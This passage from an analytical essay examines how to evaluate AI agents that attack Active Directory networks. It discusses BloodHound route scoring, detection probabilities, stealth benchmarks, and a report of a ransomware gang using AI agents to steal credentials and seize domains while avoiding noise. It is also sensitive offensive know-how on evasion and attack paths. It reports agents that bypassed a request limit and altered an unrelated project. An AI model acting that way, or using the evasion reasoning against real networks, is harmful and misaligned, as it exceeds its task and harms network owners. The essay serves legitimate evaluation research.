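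Forbidding agents to map the network would make a test less like some real attacks. Help Net Security's *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work* (2026) reports that the group behind the Aur0ra ransomware gave agents access to victims' networks. The agents mapped Active Directory, searched shared folders and backups for passwords, and in some cases gained control of the domain. The security company Sophos, which recovered the evidence, found that people still broke in and deployed the ransomware. The article doesn't mention BloodHound, so the agents may have mapped Active Directory another way.

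Human direction can also make it unclear whose choices a score measures. Van Tuyl (2026), in *Sage*, presents an open-source assistant for assumed-breach tests that plans tasks, uses BloodHound and waits for the operator's approval. It is part of Mythic, a system testers use to control software on compromised machines. According to the tool's documentation, SpecterOps' *Sage*, the assistant runs on the Mythic server rather than on those machines and can use models from several companies. If the operator rejects a plan to reset Ben's password and approves one to take over WS2, the choice is partly the operator's. An evaluator who wants to grade the model has to keep the rejected plans and score the first plan the model proposed.

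SpecterOps found that models write database queries that look right but fail or return the wrong result in BloodHound. For example, BloodHound records the right to copy a domain's password data as pointing to the domain itself, so a query that looks for it on a group finds nothing. An agent might conclude that no account has the right and choose a worse route. Nickerson now gives models a library of working queries to consult before they write their own. SpecterOps' *Chatting with Your Attack Paths* (2025), published a year earlier, described a similar catalogue as his first idea for the project.

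Training a model on examples helps only a little. In Nguyen and Vu's query-writing study, it raised the share of correct answers from 34% to 42%. The researchers collected 346 pairs of English questions and working queries from SpecterOps' query library, practitioners' guides and other public collections, and ran every query to check it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then wrote seven new versions of each question, bringing the total to 2,768 training examples. These showed the model more ways to ask each question but added no new queries.

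The trained model did better on all five test graphs, with 38% to 45% of its answers correct. Each figure is an average over ten runs of ten questions, so the improvement is unlikely to come from one lucky run. But Nguyen and Vu tested only one model before and after training. They also don't say whether they removed training queries that resembled the test questions. Leaving them in could have made the improvement look larger than it would be on new questions.

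Some of the remaining errors could send an agent to the wrong machine. When asked for computers with unsupported operating systems, a model sometimes searched for the word "unsupported" instead of the names of old Windows versions. In questions about the last 90 days, it failed to exclude accounts whose date was recorded as 0 or −1, which means "never". Nguyen and Vu recommend treating the queries as suggestions and checking them against known templates and the results they return. Without such checks, an agent could make the best possible choice from a wrong query result, and a distance score would not distinguish the query error from a bad choice.

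*Thinking in Graphs* relies mainly on saved queries. Its design, ChainGraph, connects an unmodified coding agent to Neo4j, the graph database that Ariadne also used. After each command, a script saves the output as evidence. The agent writes what it found into the graph, then runs queries that return the possible next steps and the shortest path to the goal. The path search excludes findings that the agent hasn't confirmed.

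dos Santos argues that agents lose track of long attacks because they keep everything in one running text, and that a graph would fix this. In his example, the answer to a path query took about 54 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for rereading the whole record, a saving of about 98%. He estimated both figures from character counts for a single query, and they leave out the cost of writing the graph. He also wrote the 48-node graph himself, and no agent attacked a live network. The example demonstrates that Neo4j can find a path in a graph that already contains one, but it doesn't test whether agents make better choices with ChainGraph than without it.

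For later work, he proposes letting models build a graph from a lab network and comparing it with the true one, which would be more useful to an evaluator than the distance score. A tested BloodHound graph could serve as the true one, at least for the relationships that BloodHound records. Precision would be the share of the agent's edges that are real, and recall the share of real edges that the agent found. If the network had 60 real edges and the agent reported 40 edges, 30 of them real, its precision would be 75% and its recall 50%.

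The evaluator could then grade the agent's choices against the agent's own graph. If the agent collected data only from the domain controller, it has no record of Dora's session, so Route A is the best route in its graph and choosing Ben is a good decision. If the evaluator instead compared the routes by number of edges on the full graph, the agent would lose credit for a gap in collection, because Route A is one edge longer than Route B.

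An evaluator can measure how much the reference graph helps an agent by running the same agent with and without a copy of it. If both versions reach the goal equally often, the agent can probably work out a route without the graph. If only the version with the graph succeeds, the agent can follow a route but has trouble working one out itself.

A third set of runs would test whether the agent can tell when the graph is out of date. The evaluator gives the agent a graph that includes Dora's session, then logs her off and clears her credentials from WS2 before the run starts. Trying WS2 first is still reasonable, so the evaluator looks at whether the agent, after finding nothing there, repeats the same step, claims to have Dora's account, or turns to Ben.

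## Detection, which the graph does not record

The shortest route to Domain Admins may also be the one most likely to trigger an alert. A BloodHound edge means that a step is possible, and a path search treats a step that nobody will notice the same as one that alerts a security team within seconds. SpecterOps's documentation of individual edges describes the traces a step may leave, but only in prose, so BloodHound has no numerical detection score to add up along a path.

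Real attackers weigh the risk of detection. According to Help Net Security, the people behind the Aur0ra ransomware told one of their AI agents to stop guessing domain administrators' passwords and try "other, less noisy, methods and vectors". A score based on the agent's distance from Domain Admins could not reflect that preference for quieter methods.

### How alarms can change the best route

In the invented domain, Route A runs through Ben's account and Route B runs through Dora's session on WS2, and each takes two actions. Suppose each action has a known chance of going unnoticed, and these chances are independent. The figures in this table are invented.

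| Route | First action | Second action | Chance that both go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, four edges | Reset Ben's password: 0.7 | Add an account to Domain Admins: 0.8 | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 |
| B, three edges | Take over WS2: 0.9 | Obtain Dora's credential: 0.5 | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 |

Route A is one edge longer, but an agent that takes it is more likely to reach the goal unnoticed. Scoring by edge count would penalize the agent for choosing the better route, and scoring by action count would rate the two routes equally.

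Changing a single figure can reverse the order of the routes without altering any edge in BloodHound's graph. If WS2 had weaker endpoint protection, and obtaining Dora's credential went unnoticed 70% of the time instead of 50%, Route B's chance would rise to 0.63. The routes tie when that figure is about 62%. If the company instead raised an alarm whenever someone joined Domain Admins, lowering the 0.8 on Route A to 0.6, Route A's chance would fall to 0.42, just below Route B's.

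Timing matters too. Ben may call the helpdesk about his password an hour after the reset, when the agent already controls the domain. An evaluator who counts every alarm would record this as a detection, but one who counts only alarms raised in time to stop the attack would not.

### Models with failure and detection

Mingyu Guo and Hung Nguyen, who also worked on the decoy studies, helped develop several models that assign probabilities to the edges of Active Directory graphs. The models are games in which a defender removes a limited number of edges, and an attacker who can see which edges are gone picks the best remaining route.

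*Practical Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives every edge the same 5% chance of failure. A route with *x* edges then succeeds with probability 0.95ˣ, so the shortest route is always the best. *Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (Guo, Ward and colleagues, 2022) lets the chance of failure vary, setting it at 20% for HasSession edges and 5% for AdminTo and MemberOf edges. The attacker takes the route with the highest overall chance of success.

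That one change reverses the ranking in the invented domain, assuming that Route A's two permission edges also fail 5% of the time:

| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Every edge fails 5% of the time | 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81 | 0.95³ ≈ 0.86 |
| HasSession fails 20% of the time, other edges 5% | 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81 | 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.95 ≈ 0.72 |

Neither of these models has a separate figure for detection. *Defending Active Directory by Combining Neural Network based Dynamic Program* (Goel, Neumann and colleagues, 2022) added one. In its model, detection ends the attack, but after a failure the attacker can try another edge from any account or machine it already holds. For example, an attacker who fails to crack a strong password can try another route. If *p*_d is an edge's chance of detection and *p*_f its chance of failure, the chance of success is 1 − *p*_d − *p*_f. On a path of three edges, each with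 a 10% chance of detection and a 20% chance of failure, the attacker gets through 34% of the time, fails undetected 44% of the time, and is caught 22% of the time.

An attacker that fails undetected can try another route, so the order in which it tries them matters. Suppose an attempt to obtain Dora's credential has a 50% chance of detection, a 20% chance of undetected failure, and a 30% chance of success. Every other risk in the invented example is a risk of detection. An agent that tries Route B first succeeds there 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% of the time and fails undetected 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of the time. After an undetected failure it can try Route A, so its total chance of success is 0.27 + 0.18 × 0.56, or about 37%, compared with 56% for an agent that starts with Route A.

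An evaluator could use these chances to grade individual moves. Taking over WS2 first lowers the agent's best chance from 56% to about 50%, because the agent risks detection there, though it can still switch to Route A afterwards. Trying for Dora's credential next lowers it further. An evaluator who used only distance would rate taking over WS2 and resetting Ben's password as equally good first moves.

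The best order is hard to calculate on a large graph. Each edge may be untried, successful or failed, so a graph with *m* edges has up to 3ᵐ states. Goel and colleagues proved that finding the attacker's best policy is #P-hard, so no efficient exact method is known. They still solved a synthetic graph with 500 computers exactly, because only 105 of its 1,493 nodes had a path to Domain Admins and they could merge chains without branches into single edges. For 1,000 computers, they had to estimate the attacker's chances with a neural network. A five-machine range with a modest number of routes should be small enough to solve exactly.

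But the probabilities in these papers are assumptions. Goel and colleagues drew the probabilities of detection and failure at random, in one version from between 0 and 20%. On the 500-computer graph, the attacker's chance of success against the best defence was about 90% in that version and about 85% with two other distributions. Assumed probabilities are acceptable for comparing defenders' algorithms, since each algorithm faces the same ones, but less so for grading an agent, because a different draw could turn a good choice into a mistake.

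The figures may also change during a test. *Optimizing Cyber Defense in Dynamic Active Directories through Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 paper, accounts for changing networks by blocking the edges that minimise the attacker's average success rate over many snapshots of the graph. An evaluator could also average over snapshots, but would still need real probabilities for each snapshot.

### Measuring detection on a range

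The obvious way to get real figures is to repeat each step many times on the range with the defences running and count how often they detect it. With 100 attempts to obtain Dora's credential, a measured detection rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. That would be just enough to distinguish it from the 62% at which the two routes tie, if the evaluator knew the other three figures exactly. If each attempt takes three minutes and restoring the machines after each one takes ten, measuring this one edge takes about 22 hours.

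A commercial security product may not behave the same way throughout those hours. In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Prinos and Brush (2026) tested Microsoft Defender XDR, which monitors computers and can respond to attacks automatically, on an eight-machine version of GOAD. The attacker was NodeZero, an automated penetration testing tool sold by their employer, Horizon3.ai. Language models acted as the defender by choosing which of Defender's rules to turn on.

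Before the language models made any changes, Prinos and Brush ran NodeZero to get a baseline. On 18 May, they recorded 111 automatic containment events, in which Defender restricts what an account can do. On 20 May, with the same configuration, they recorded 991.

Some of that increase may have come from Prinos and Brush's earlier tests. Alerts left over from previous runs had raised the machines' risk scores, and in early trials Defender stopped NodeZero so quickly that several runs in a row produced almost no results. Once they began clearing alerts and resetting risk scores between runs, the baseline counts fell to 2 and 71. The chance of detecting a step can therefore depend on what happened before it, whereas the invented example multiplies probabilities as if the steps were independent.

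Detection can also depend on the account. In the tests after the baseline, Defender's containment applied almost entirely to robb.stark, an account that NodeZero took over early in its attack. Defender did not contain the administrator account or the other accounts NodeZero used. A single detection figure for all HasSession edges would average over accounts with very different risks.

One Defender rule is meant to stop the theft of credentials from memory. Prinos and Brush counted 55 alarms from this rule and 370 attempts by NodeZero to extract credentials. The true detection rate could be higher or lower than the 15% these counts suggest. Ordinary Windows processes set off most of the alarms, and none came within a minute of a matching attempt. Defender also reports such events at most once an hour for each process, so the log may leave out some real detections.

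Published detection rates, which an evaluator could use instead, have similar problems. Prinos and Brush cite research in which the detection rules of three security products covered 48% to 55% of the techniques in MITRE ATT&CK. A product that covers a technique may still miss an attack that uses it.

A recorded alarm doesn't mean that a person noticed it, either. In another study that Prinos and Brush cite, security teams received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and only 0.01% related to real attacks. Before measuring detection, the evaluator has to decide whether it means a log entry, an automatic block or a defender's response.

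### Finding routes and avoiding detection

Even without reliable figures for each edge, several tests suggest that skill at attacking a network and skill at avoiding detection can develop separately. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 22 short challenges in three areas:

| Area | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
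| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

GPT-6 Astra also did much better than the older model on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of long attack scenarios, with an average success rate of 59% compared with 27%. Its evasion score hardly changed. Irregular doesn't say how many of the 22 challenges test evasion, and it scores evasion as a separate set of tasks, so the 52% evasion score is not the chance that GPT-6 Astra would get through a network unnoticed.

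In *StealthBench*, Dawson and Wood (2026) scored each run for both success and stealth. They gave eight models 14 tasks based on mistakes that real security-testing agents had made. Each task could be solved carefully or recklessly, and the instructions didn't mention stealth. Three language models read the full record of each run and voted on whether the agent had been stealthy.

Agents solved the task in 68.4% of 771 runs, but they did so stealthily in only 43.8%. Recalculating from the published rates shows how differently the models behaved when they succeeded:

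| Model | Runs solved | Solved stealthily, share of all runs | Share of solved runs that were stealthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | 103 of 119 | 50.4% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95 of 117 | 53.8% | 66% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44 of 69 | 34.8% | 55% |
| Trinity Large Thinking | 47 of 115 | 34.8% | 85% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Trinity have the same combined score for different reasons. Trinity solved only 41% of its runs but was usually stealthy when it succeeded. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 64% but was stealthy in only about half of its successes. A single score that multiplied or averaged the two abilities would not show this difference.

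The ranking is less certain than the general gap because some models had more runs on the easier tasks. Dawson and Wood say that unequal numbers of runs don't bias the comparison, because they calculate each rate from the model's own runs. But Claude Opus 4.8 had ten runs on each of the five tasks it always solved stealthily and between five and nine on each of those it never did. If every task counts equally, its score falls from 53.8% to 45.0%, while Nemotron 3 Ultra, which had five runs on each task, stays at 40.0%.

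StealthBench is also only indirect evidence about Active Directory, because its tasks are attacks on web applications. No security product was running to detect the attacks. The judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, were also among the models tested. They agreed on 90% to 94% of runs, but Dawson and Wood haven't yet compared the judges' verdicts with human experts' verdicts. Some of the faults the judges looked for, such as deleting a customer's data, are as much about causing harm as about being noticed.

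Dawson and Wood examined eight runs in which agents acted recklessly, chosen because the agents had written down their reasoning. Several agents recognised a request limit as a defence but treated it as an obstacle. Another proved its point safely and then changed an existing project. An agent like that could follow a short route through a BloodHound graph and still set off alarms with unnecessary steps.

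*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) tested attacking agents against active AI defenders. The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to imitate one of five known state-backed hacking groups. The defender was either the same model or a smaller one and had 30 minutes to prepare. Each pairing ran once on an enterprise network of about 20 machines and once on a military network of about 15.

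The attackers compromised the enterprise network in all ten runs, taking over between 2 and 12 machines. On the military network, all ten runs ended in a successful defence or a stalemate. Detection took from 8 minutes to more than two hours, and in three runs the defender never detected the attacker.

Detection and the outcome didn't always go together:

- In one enterprise run, the attacker took over the whole domain in 84 minutes and the defender never noticed.
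- In another, the defender detected the attacker within 21 minutes but still lost four machines.
- In one military run, the defender missed an attacker that made more than 80,000 password guesses, but the attack failed anyway.

The second of these runs contradicts Goel and colleagues' assumption that detection ends the attack. A defender also has to respond effectively, and some of these defenders locked themselves out of their own machines while trying. An evaluator who used the Goel model on such a range would need to replace the chance of detection with the chance that a defender detects and stops the attack.

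Balassone and colleagues conclude that the layout of the network alone decided who won. The military network was divided into separate segments, and the enterprise network was much more open. But the comparison covers only two networks, and layout wasn't the only difference between them, because the enterprise network also had known passwords on some of its security tools. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which develops the attacking framework and the smaller defending model.

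The agents took over accounts and machines in many of the same ways as the groups they were imitating, but no agent used conventional evasion methods, even though several of those groups are known for evasion. An evaluator who checked only the agents' route through the graph would have missed this difference.

### Leaving detection out of a capability test

Evaluators can reasonably reply that they aren't trying to measure detection. It is useful to know whether an agent can take over an undefended domain, and a defender may stop the attack before the evaluator finds out. When Defender blocked NodeZero in the early trials, Prinos and Brush learned almost nothing about the later stages of the attack. A low score on a defended range could mean that the agent is weak or that the defence is good.

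Detection also depends partly on the network. The same agent taking the same route might go unnoticed in one company and lose its account within a minute in another. Leaving defences out makes results easier to compare between laboratories and gives a rough idea of what the agent could do if nobody responded. For instance, dos Santos compares models by coverage, precision, time to compromise and completed attack chains, all of which are meaningful without a detection rate.

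An evaluator who leaves out detection has to say so and limit the conclusions accordingly. The fastest agent on an undefended range may not be the most dangerous on a defended one. If nobody responded to alarms, as in Zero Energy, readers need to know that before they apply the success rate to a company with a security team. They also need to know whether the agent had any reason to avoid detection. StealthBench's agents were not told to, and even Aur0ra's operators had to tell theirs to make less noise.

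An evaluator can use the BloodHound graph to check whether each hop was valid, measure how far the agent got, and see that Route B has fewer edges than Route A. But the evaluator can't conclude from the graph that an agent chose badly by taking Route A, because the agent may have avoided an alarm that the graph doesn't represent.

An evaluator who wants to include detection can record the alarms from each run and publish them next to the route, without assigning a probability to every edge. For example, the evaluator might report that one agent reached Domain Admins through Ben in 40 minutes and set off two alarms, while another went through Dora in 25 minutes and set off nine, the first before it left WS2. Readers who care about speed could then rank the two agents differently from readers who care about stealth.
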